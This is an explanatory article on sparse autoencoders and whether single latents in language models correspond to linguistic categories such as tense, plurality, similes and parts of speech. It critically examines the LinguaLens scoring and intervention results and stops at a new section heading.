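# Sparse Autoencoder Features and Linguistic Phenomena: Does One Feature Suffice for One Phenomenon?

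## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and what does "one feature per phenomenon" claim?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in that list is a latent. The texts on which a given latent is above zero often share something recognisable, such as Arabic script or plural nouns, which has encouraged researchers to treat latents as concepts. Many papers call a latent an "SAE feature", but grammarians already use "feature" for properties like number and tense, so "latent" avoids confusion.

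Linguistics has a much older inventory of categories, such as noun and verb, singular and plural, past tense, passive, and subject-verb agreement. Whether SAE latents match these categories is an empirical question that few people have studied. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 SAE studies and found only eight with linguistic structure as their main topic. The strongest possible answer is "one feature per phenomenon", meaning that each grammatical category has its own latent and that this one latent suffices. This answer combines several claims, and some of them can be true without the others.

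### Why researchers stopped looking at single neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this literature, this vector has 512 numbers. One part of each layer, the attention mechanism, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, when a model is processing "the men in the park", attention can make the plurality of "men" available at "park", where the model must predict "are" rather than "is". Another part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately, using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts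 the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Language models would be easiest to investigate if each category had its own neuron. Some neurons do look like that, but they seem to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to match single categories. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could transform all the vectors in such a space, build the reverse transformation into the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically even though every coordinate has changed. The architecture doesn't favour any one set of axes in that space, so there is no particular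 reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

A proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. To see when a network uses superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five input properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

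Superposition works as long as properties rarely occur together. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also gives a reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the remaining two. A cut-off just above 0.31 removes these false readings. But when two non-neighbouring properties are present together, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the cut-off. The absent property between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so it is the only one above the cut-off. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition for superposition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

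Grammar fits this condition less well than the usual examples. Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge are rare, whereas at least a fifth of the words in ordinary English prose are nouns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, notes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition and that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. So the theory that motivates SAEs does not by itself predict how a model should store a category as common as "noun".

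Superposition is easy to confuse with the older idea of distributed representations, which Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Smolensky described in the 1980s. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern across many units, and every unit takes part in many concepts. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a many-to-many relationship between neurons and concepts. Superposition accepts this about neurons but adds the assumption that in some other, longer list of coordinates, each concept has a single entry and few entries are active at a time. The hope of finding one latent for the plural depends on this assumption. If it is false, the plural could be a pattern across latents, just as it was across neurons.

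The claim's meaning also depends on what counts as a feature of a network. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They leaned towards the last. "Plural" is a feature under the second definition, because grammarians understand it, but it might not be under the third, since a large enough network might instead have neurons for narrower properties, such as plural names of animals or plurals after a numeral.

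### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, every activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, and the stock should be recoverable from a great many such sums. An SAE is a cheap, approximate way of recovering it. Researchers freeze the language model, run it over a large body of text and record the vectors at one chosen place, for instance the residual stream after the third layer. Call one of these vectors x and its length d. The SAE's encoder compares x with m templates, one for each latent:

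z = ReLU(E x + a)

Row i of the matrix E is the template for latent i, the vector a holds an adjustable offset for each latent, and ReLU replaces every negative result by zero. The number zᵢ is the activation of latent i on this token. When it is above zero, the latent "fires". The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the latents that fired:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that this latent adds to the rebuilt activation in proportion to its strength. Training adjusts all of these quantities so as to make the following loss small:

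L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with the latents' total activation and so pushes most latents to zero; λ sets its weight. Decoder directions must keep a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector by halving a latent's activation and doubling its decoder direction. Neither term refers to meaning or grammar. If a latent matches the plural, that is because a direction for the plural helped to rebuild the original vectors with a low penalty.

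The number of latents m, or dictionary size, exceeds d, often by a wide margin. Bricken and colleagues mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and their largest had 131,072. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses 32 latents per dimension. Because m exceeds d, an autoencoder without a sparsity rule could copy each coordinate of x into its own latent, which would rebuild x perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it.

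Newer SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 penalty grows with activation strength, so it shrinks the activations of latents that should fire strongly. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of E x + a for each token. JumpReLU learns a threshold θᵢ for each latent, leaves entries above it unchanged, and sets those below it to zero. Gated SAEs determine whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than others. A Matryoshka SAE nests several dictionaries inside one another. It is trained to reconstruct the activation from a small first group of latents alone, from a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full list. General latents therefore tend to appear early in the list and specific ones later.

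These choices affect what a researcher will find. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic experiment with 128 known directions in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k set to 20 and 23.4% with k set to 50. Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, or whether a definite set exists, so researchers can't choose k this way. If a search finds no latent for the passive, the limitation may be in the SAE's dictionary rather than in the language model.

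An SAE's reconstruction x̂ also never equals the original vector x, and the remainder x − x̂ may carry grammatical information of its own. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP brings to its predictions. They advise treating that figure with considerable caution, since capturing the rest may require a long tail of increasingly rare latents.

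### The 2023 papers and the Arabic script latent

The expectation that each latent has one meaning goes back to two papers that appeared within weeks of each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a latent, they had GPT-4 describe the texts on which it fired, then had a language model use that description to predict its activation on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On average, latents scored well above neurons, random directions and the components found by standard statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. The first five latents in one dictionary, which were not picked for their interpretability, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55,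 0.57 and 0.19. Even the best of the five hardly has a single meaning, since its description is "the number '5'", with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. One member of the team, who did not know which were latents and which were neurons, rated how well an explanation fitted each one at different activation strengths. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, while a 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis. The sample was small (162 latents and neurons), but the gap was large, and latents also scored higher in automated ratings.

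Their case study of a latent for Arabic script set the pattern for much later work. Script is convenient to study because Unicode, the standard table of characters, defines which characters belong to it, so the team could score each token by how much likelier it was in Arabic script than in the data overall. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. The latent also missed some Arabic text. It did not fire on several instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer split a character into two tokens, the latent fired only on the last, and a different latent covered the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the script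 was 0.74.

The team then ablated the latent, meaning they set it to zero while the model ran, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. When they instead held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a string of numbers from 1 to 10, the continuation switched to Arabic script. No neuron behaved comparably. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer with a different random starting point yielded a latent whose activity correlated with the original's at 0.91.

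The work is impressive, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked cases that were easy to check. Two other reservations matter more to a linguist. First, the latent responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu alike, so it matches a writing system rather than a language or a grammatical category. Second, the measured fit also depends on how well the researcher has defined the category. A latent for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.38 with its definition. The team mainly blamed the definition, which also included hexadecimal strings that have their own latent. Unicode defines Arabic script precisely, but grammarians disagree about where "adjective" stops and "participle" begins, and any such disagreement will show up as a poor fit.

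Both papers argued that a latent has one meaning, which does not imply that a phenomenon has one latent. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) still defines an interpretable feature by its correspondence to the presence or absence of a single concept. Every latent in a dictionary could have exactly one meaning while the plural takes up thirty latents, each for one sort of plural. Bricken and colleagues said openly that they cared more about showing that the latent fired on nothing else than about showing that it fired everywhere it should, because the former rules out polysemanticity. The claim of one latent per phenomenon requires both conditions to hold.

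### Four tests

"One feature per phenomenon" can mean at least four things, each with its own test. Coverage requires the latent to fire on every instance of the phenomenon, and exclusivity requires it to fire on nothing else. Causal effect requires that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Single location requires the latent to appear in only one layer.

A latent reported by Cunningham and colleagues seems to meet the criteria of exclusivity and causal effect but fails on coverage. It fires almost entirely on apostrophes, with weak activity on similar punctuation. Ablating it lowers the logit of a following "s" more than that of any other token, which makes sense for possessives and "let's". But other latents respond to the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't". In this case at least, the latents divide apostrophes by what comes next in the text, which is what the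 model has to predict.

A latent can also fire in the right places without affecting the model's behaviour. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that not all the latents that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb when altered. An SAE learns only from activations, so a latent may reflect regularities in them that later layers do not use for the behaviour in question.

Causal tests usually rely on minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the phenomenon under study, such as "the man in the park" and "the men in the park", each stopping before the verb. In activation patching, researchers run the model on the first sentence, replace a chosen latent's value with its value on the second, and measure how far the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are". To change only the latent's contribution, they replace x with x + D(z′ − z), in the notation above, where D is the matrix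 of decoder directions and z′ is the edited activations. This preserves the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If they insert the SAE's reconstruction instead, that part is lost, and the effect of losing it mixes with the effect of the edit.

Such an experiment cannot show on its own whether the model normally uses a latent. If two latents both pass the subject's number on to the verb, ablating either one may change nothing, even though the model normally uses both. An intervention can also change the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which patching along a direction changed the model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until the edit.

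BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, grouped under twelve phenomena such as subject-verb agreement, ellipsis and the licensing of words like "ever". One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. BLiMP was designed to test the behaviour of whole models, so it needs care when used to find latents. If a pair contrasts "are" with "is", the activation of a latent for the word "are" will differ between the two sentences as reliably as that of a latent for agreement. The labels also apply to whole sentences, while latents fire on tokens, so researchers have to decide which token should show the violation.

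The question of whether a feature has a single location hardly came up in the founding case study, because the model had only one layer. In a deeper model, each layer normally has its own SAE, and the numbering of latents in one SAE is unrelated to the numbering in the next. The residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, so a latent for the plural in one layer probably has a near-copy in the following one. A strict reading of "one feature per phenomenon" would count that as a failure, while a milder reading would accept copies that do the same thing.

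### Precision and recall

Exclusivity and coverage are matters of degree, and the standard measures for them are precision and recall. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that fall on the phenomenon, and recall is the share of the phenomenon's instances on which the latent fires. Bricken and colleagues call these "specificity" and "sensitivity", but "specificity" has a different definition in medical statistics. Suppose that a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 200 are plural nouns. Latent A fires on 180 tokens, and 150 of these are plural nouns. Latent B fires on 45 other tokens, and 40 of these are plural nouns.

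| | Fires on | Of these, plural nouns | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 180 | 150 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Latent B | 45 | 40 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| A or B | 225 | 190 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a latent that never fired would be right about 800 of the 1,000 tokens, compared with 920 for latent A. Precision and recall also depend on how strongly a latent must activate to count as firing. If only strong activations count, A might fire on just 100 tokens, 98 of them plural nouns, for a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.49. For the Arabic script latent, the share of correct firings similarly rose from 25% to 98% as activation grew. Almost any latent will therefore look exclusive to one phenomenon if a paper shows only the texts on which it fires most strongly.

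On these numbers, one latent does not suffice for the plural, and two nearly do. But adding latents can never lower recall, and a dictionary has thousands to choose from, so a group chosen on one text has to be tested on another. The interpretation also depends on which tokens each latent catches. If B's 40 plurals are all irregular, like "children" and "mice", then A covers regular plurals and B covers irregular ones, which is a standard grammatical distinction. If the 40 have nothing in common, the cause may lie in the dictionary, through feature splitting (a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one) or feature absorption (a general latent stays at zero where a more specific one has taken in its direction). If A's 30 false alarms are verbs such as "runs" and "sleeps", then A probably responds to a final "s", and its precision of 0.83 for the plural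 would reflect English spelling more than grammatical number.

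## How do researchers find the latents for a phenomenon, and how well do they fit?

To compute precision and recall for a latent, researchers need a text with every instance of the phenomenon marked. Such texts exist for plural nouns, but they are scarce for similes, polite requests or cleft sentences like "it was Ann who called". Researchers can instead write pairs of sentences, one with the phenomenon and one without, and look for latents that activate differently on the two.

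In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. These cover morphology (the forms of words), syntax, semantics and pragmatics (how context and a speaker's intentions shape meaning). For each phenomenon, the team wrote 50 sentences that contain it and 50 counterparts that do not. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using a separate TopK SAE for each of its 32 layers. Each SAE keeps 128 latents active per token. One latent is numbered 248,164, so the dictionaries must be very large.

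### Searching by contrast

Jing and colleagues set two main requirements for a counterpart. The edit should change only the smallest unit that carries the phenomenon, and it should preserve the sentence's content. For example, they replace "is eaten" with "eats" to remove the passive. The two requirements often conflict. In "the fish is eaten", that replacement makes the fish the eater instead of the food. Similarly, no edit can remove a past tense without moving the event in time. Another of their examples changes "Her eyes shine like stars" to "Her eyes shine", which removes the comparison along with the simile.

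The search then has three steps. For every latent k, the team computes the average difference in activation between the N sentences with the phenomenon (s⁺) and their counterparts (s⁻):

effect of k = (1/N) Σ [aₖ(s⁺) − aₖ(s⁻)]

The researchers keep the quarter of latents with the largest differences in either direction and rank them by how reliably each one switches on and off with the phenomenon. They then use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to examine the activations of the top ten and reject those that seem to respond to something else. Their diagram of the procedure also includes a human check.

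The two sentences in such a contrast share most of their words, so a latent for their common topic will tend to fire on both and be excluded. But the contrast doesn't exclude latents for other things that change together with the phenomenon. Another of the team's examples turns "I like these books" into "I like these book". A latent that separates the two might respond to the plural, to a final "s", or to the agreement between "these" and its noun. More pairs of the same type would not distinguish these possibilities, so a researcher would also need other types, such as "children" against "child".

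### Sufficiency and necessity

The ranking uses two probabilities, both of which treat a latent as simply on or off in a sentence. The probability of sufficiency (PS) answers the following question: if the latent is off in the counterpart, how often does adding the phenomenon switch it on? The probability of necessity (PN) concerns the opposite edit: if the latent is on in the sentence with the phenomenon, how often does removing the phenomenon switch it off? Jing and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which they call feature representation confidence (FRC):

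FRC = 2 · PS · PN / (PS + PN)

The harmonic mean stays low if either probability is low, so a latent can't make up for poor sufficiency with excellent necessity.

Suppose that a latent behaves as follows on 50 pairs for the plural:

| | Off in the counterpart | On in the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| On in the sentence with a plural | 32 | 4 |
| Off in the sentence with a plural | 8 | 6 |

The latent is off in 40 counterparts, and adding the plural switches it on in 32 of these pairs, so PS is 32/40 = 0.80. It is on in 36 of the sentences with a plural, and removing the plural switches it off in 32 of these pairs, so PN is 32/36 = 0.89. FRC is then 0.84.

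This calculation leaves out the six pairs in the bottom right-hand corner, in which the latent fires only when the plural is absent. They are the clearest evidence against the latent, yet FRC would still be 0.84 if there were sixty of them. An appendix to the paper gives different formulas for PN and PS, based on the overall rates at which the latent is on, which are 36/50 = 0.72 with the plural and 10/50 = 0.20 without it. PN is the difference between these rates divided by 0.72, and PS is the difference divided by 0.80, the share of counterparts in which the latent is off. On the same 50 pairs, this gives a PN of 0.72, a PS of 0.65 and an FRC of 0.68. The two versions agree only if no pair has the latent on without the plural and off with it. Their baselines also differ, since a latent that fired at random on half of all sentences would score about 0.5 in the main version and about 0 in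 the appendix version.

The scores also depend on the activation at which a latent counts as active. Jing and colleagues set this threshold at the latent's median activation over the full corpus. This can't be the whole rule, because a sparse latent is inactive on most text, so its median would be zero and every sentence would reach the threshold. When they calculate PN, they also disregard activations below a fifth of the latent's maximum, and they give three examples of what they leave out. A latent for agentive suffixes, the endings that turn a verb into a word for the person who does the action, activates at 0.97 on "journalist" and 0.20 on "newspaper". A latent for intransitive verbs activates at 1.37 on "traveled" and 0.36 on "drove" in "drove the car", where the verb is transitive. A latent for similes activates at 3.29 on "like" in "like stars in the night sky" and 0.56 on "like"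 in "He looks like his father".

The team interprets these weak activations as a by-product of processing that fades in later layers, as if the model first represented many possible readings and then narrowed them to one. That may be right, but "newspaper" has the ending of an agent noun without being one, and "looks like his father" has the form of a simile without being one. Such cases show whether a latent follows the grammar or a surface cue. Leaving out the weak activations raises PN, so the published scores describe only a latent's stronger activations.

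### How well the latents fit

Jing and colleagues averaged PS, PN and FRC over the phenomena in each domain. The table also gives the latents' average maximum activation in an early layer and a late one.

| Domain | Language | PS | PN | FRC | Max. activation, layer 8 | Max. activation, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | English | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.89 |
| Morphology | Chinese | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 1.36 |
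| Syntax | English | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| Syntax | Chinese | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 3.37 |
| Semantics | English | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 2.01 |
| Semantics | Chinese | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 2.18 |
| Pragmatics | English | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 1.33 to 2.03 |
| Pragmatics | Chinese | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.56 |

For English pragmatics, the last column runs from the value in layer 24 (1.33) to the value in layer 30 (2.03).

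These scores are respectable, especially for phenomena as loose as politeness, but they are well short of what "one feature per phenomenon" requires. In English morphology, adding the phenomenon failed 27% of the time to activate a latent that had been off, and removing it failed a fifth of the time to deactivate one that had been on. Morphology has the lowest scores in both languages, though one might expect it to do best because an ending is visible in the spelling. PS is below PN in every row, so the latents fail to activate when the phenomenon is added more often than they stay active when it is removed. The exclusion of weak activations may account for part of that gap.

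The averages also cover only the best latents found. For each phenomenon, Jing and colleagues averaged over the latents that GPT-4o had accepted, or over the three with the highest FRC if it had accepted more than three. Choosing latents for their high FRC and then reporting that same FRC makes the fit look better than it would on new sentences. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), which also starts from paired sentences, holds out 20% of them as a test set, but Jing and colleagues report no such split. The averages don't show whether three latents for the plural miss the same sentences or different ones, which determines whether the three together would cover the category.

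PN is not a full test of exclusivity either, because it compares each sentence only with its own counterpart. A latent for the passive that also fired on recipes would keep a perfect PN as long as no recipe appeared among the pairs. The team's list of phenomena allows a harder test because many entries overlap. It includes the past tense, the irregular past tense, reference to past time, the past progressive and the past perfect, as well as both linking verbs in general and "be" as a linking verb. A latent for the past tense should fire on most of the sentences for the other past categories too. Whether that is a failure of exclusivity depends on which of these categories one treats as separate phenomena, and the grammar books do not settle that.

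### What happens when researchers change the latents

Jing and colleagues also tested whether a latent has a causal effect by setting it to 10 (enhancement) or 0 (ablation) while the model generated text. They compared the result with text generated with the SAE in place but unedited, so that the SAE's reconstruction error affected both texts. Human evaluators could not easily see the effect of changing a single latent in one layer, so the team asked GPT-4o which of two texts, each cut to 100 tokens, showed the phenomenon more prominently. An intervention succeeded if enhancement made the phenomenon more prominent or ablation made it less so. As a control, they repeated the test with random latents from the same layer.

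Their summary score, feature intervention confidence (FIC), first expresses each success rate relative to its control:

enhancement effect = (latent − control) / (1 − control)

ablation effect = (latent − control) / latent

FIC is the harmonic mean of the enhancement and ablation effects, multiplied by 100. For politeness, enhancement succeeded in 60% of runs against 32% for the control, so the effect is 0.28/0.68 = 0.41. Ablation succeeded in 44% against 20% for the control, so the effect is 0.24/0.44 = 0.55. The harmonic mean is 0.469, which gives the published FIC of 46.9. The two effects have different denominators. If the ablation effect used the enhancement formula, it would be 0.24/0.80 = 0.30, and the FIC for politeness would fall to 34.7.

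| Phenomenon | Layer | Enhancement, latent / control (%) | Ablation, latent / control (%) | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 12 / 4 | 48 / 44 | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 52 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 22.9 |
| Causality | 22 | 32 / 20 | 40 / 36 | 12.0 |
| Simile | 26 | 72 / 52 | 48 / 52 | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 31 | 60 / 32 | 44 / 20 | 46.9 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that "all 6 features exhibit clear causal effects", although their table lists only five phenomena. Enhancement beats its control in all five. Ablation, which comes closer to testing whether the model normally relies on a latent, beats its control by a wide margin only for politeness. The margin is 8 percentage points for linking verbs and 4 each for the past tense and causality. For similes, ablating the latent did slightly worse than ablating random latents.

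The simile result also shows a flaw in the score. When an effect is negative, the team uses half its absolute value so that one failed intervention does not reduce the FIC to zero. As a result, the score rises as a negative effect gets stronger, even though this is evidence against the latent. If ablating the simile latent had succeeded in only 30% of runs against 52% for the control, a much worse result, the FIC would have risen to 39.0. The formula also gives 7.6 for the reported rates, not the published 6.9.

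The reliability of these margins depends on the number of runs. Jing and colleagues say they ran 50 experiments per phenomenon and averaged the results over three latents. Yet all twenty percentages in the table are multiples of 4, as 25 runs on a single latent would produce. With 50 runs, we would expect about half of them to be odd multiples of 2. If there were 25 runs, the ablation results for the past tense and causality each differ from their controls by a single run. Even for politeness, enhancement would have succeeded 15 times against the control's 8, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time (using Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts). With 50 runs and the same percentages, that probability would be about 1%.

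The size of the edit is another difficulty. The simile latent had an activation of 3.29 on a clear simile, so setting it to 10 roughly triples a strong natural response. But the average maximum for English morphology in layer 8 is only 0.35, and 10 is nearly thirty times that. When the team enhanced the layer 8 past-tense latent, the model's output became barely coherent, though full of verbs like "asked", "had" and "told". They report that past-tense forms became much more frequent, yet the success rate was only 12%. This may be because the judge was instructed to assess prominence by accuracy and fit with the context as well as by frequency, so a text with more past-tense verbs can still lose the comparison if it makes no sense.

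Language models have known weaknesses as judges of paired texts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour a text because of its position, and that they may prefer text with low perplexity, which is text that a language model can predict easily. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone cannot separate a text's quality from a judge's preferences about presentation. Its tests of fifteen judges found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models and none in the most capable ones, so researchers have to test each judge for the task at hand. The control group removes any bias that affects both groups equally, but not the effect of an edit that damages the text more than a random edit does.

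Random latents are also a poor control for ablation. At most 128 of the dictionary's roughly quarter of a million or more latents are active on any token. A random latent is therefore zero on nearly every token, where setting it to zero changes nothing. The control rates of 20% to 52% must mostly reflect random variation in the generated texts or the judge's verdicts. Jing and colleagues suggest that interventions on random latents lower the quality of the output, which makes sense for enhancement but hardly for ablation. A better control would ablate latents that are just as active on the same text but unrelated to the phenomenon.

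The team's sample outputs are convincing for politeness but less so for similes. In the politeness example, the unedited model produced "May I have your phone number?", the enhanced one added "please", and the ablated one produced "OK, what is your name?". When prompted to describe winter, the enhanced model wrote of the weight of its breath and "an icy haze", which the team counts as a simile although it is a metaphor. When prompted for a simile about love, the unedited model produced "Love is the burning passion of a summer night", which is also a metaphor. The ablated output contains no simile, but this doesn't show that ablation removed one, because the unedited output had none either.

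### Do several latents control a phenomenon together?

Jing and colleagues suggest that ablation had weak effects because several latents may control the same phenomenon, so that when one is ablated the others compensate. This would count directly against "one feature per phenomenon", and the team ran an experiment that can test it. In layer 26 they had found four latents for similes and four for politeness. They changed one, two, three or all four at once, chosen at random, with 200 enhancement runs and 200 ablation runs for each phenomenon. The controls changed equal numbers of random latents.

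If the four latents compensated for one another, ablating all of them should have a much larger effect than ablating one. Ablation did succeed more often as the number of latents grew, but this also happened in the control group. Enhancement succeeded less often as the number grew, again in both groups. After the team adjusted for the controls, the effect hardly changed between one latent and four. Some larger set of latents may still jointly control the phenomenon, but this experiment gives no evidence that the four found by the search do.

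Latents in layer 26 that the search missed could compensate for the edit, as could the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Earlier layers are a less likely source. If the edit applies to every token, copies of the latent in layers 0 to 25 can reach the later layers only through the residual stream, which the edit has altered. Layers 27 to 31 might also recompute the simile from the information that remains.

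A simpler explanation is that the search finds the wrong kind of latent. LinguaLens selects latents by when they fire, but a latent that detects a pattern in the input may not help produce it in the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured these two roles separately in Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much boosting the latent after a neutral prompt raises the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list.

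In a sample of 100 latents per layer, those in the first half of the model had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third had the reverse. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but boosting it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared. A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

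Selecting latents by output score made steering more effective on AxBench, a benchmark for methods of steering a model's output. For SAEs in layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, selection raised the score from 0.293 in Arad and colleagues' own run to 0.546. The benchmark's original results gave a score of 0.191, so only part of the increase over that figure comes from selection. In layer 31, selection raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470.

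This fits some of the LinguaLens results. The politeness latent, which had the strongest effect, is in the last layer, and the past-tense latent, which had one of the weakest, is in layer 8. Five phenomena, each tested in a different layer, are too few to separate the influence of the layer from that of the phenomenon. Computing output scores for the LinguaLens latents would test this more directly, but the score relies on a short list of tokens, which suits a latent for "hair" or "please" much better than one for relative clauses.

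The newer *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for latents, scores these properties separately: how prominently a latent fires on its concept, how well it ignores similar but irrelevant patterns, and how far it steers the output. The steering score counts only the gain beyond the stronger control condition, and the benchmark separately assesses breakdown in the generated text. It would therefore record the incoherent past-tense output as a problem of text quality, rather than only as part of a low success rate.

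### Layers and languages in LinguaLens

Jing and colleagues also used their latents to map where phenomena appear in the model. They ran 50 English sentences through all 32 layers, matched the active latents against the ones they had found, and listed the ten phenomena with the most frequent and strongest activations. From these lists they distinguished four stages:

| Layers | Main content | Examples |
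|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Morphology and basic syntax | Past tense, noun plural, passive |
| 3–8 | Complex syntax | Relative clauses, ellipsis, cleft sentences |
| 9–16 | Discourse and pragmatics | Tag questions, discourse markers, politeness |
| 17–31 | Deeper semantics and rhetoric | Personification, metaphor, politeness |

The stages describe which phenomena are most prominent in which layers, but a phenomenon can also appear outside its stage. Politeness and euphemism appear in the last two stages, and metaphor appears in the second and fourth. The intervention experiment uses a past-tense latent from layer 8 and a linking-verb latent from layer 18, although both phenomena belong to the stage that ends at layer 2.

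Two case studies compare layer 6 with layer 15. In a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, the latent for its referent, "apple", was inactive on the pronoun in layer 6 and active in layer 15. In a sentence that uses "fire" as a metaphor for the sun without mentioning the sun, a latent for fire was active in layer 6. By layer 15 it had weakened, and a latent for the sun had become active. Both results are suggestive, but each case study uses only one type of sentence.

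To compare languages, the team matched 24 English phenomena with Chinese ones of similar function and computed, for each layer, the share of the English latents that were also Chinese latents. The overlap was greater for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax, and greater in the first 16 layers than in the last 16. The morphological comparison rests on only two pairs, compared with eleven for syntax, six for semantics and five for pragmatics. An appendix describes a search on equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, which the team designed to favour latents that respond in both languages. If the comparison used latents from that search, it would overstate the overlap.

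## Does each part of speech have its own latent?

Parts of speech can be studied with existing annotated texts, without specially written sentence pairs like those in LinguaLens. In a treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences, every word has exactly one part-of-speech tag. Traditional grammars of European languages distinguish about eight parts of speech. Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme for many languages, has 17 tags and assumes that every word in any language fits one of them, as *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech* (2026) explains. It separates auxiliaries from other verbs and proper nouns from common ones, and it has tags for punctuation, symbols and, under the label X, everything else.

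Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for the latents that correspond to each of these 17 tags. They conclude that each tag has a group of latents rather than a single one, from four for coordinating conjunctions to about eighty for adjectives. The groups predict the tags on new text, but their sizes are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on how the team selected the latents.

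### From a probe to a group of latents

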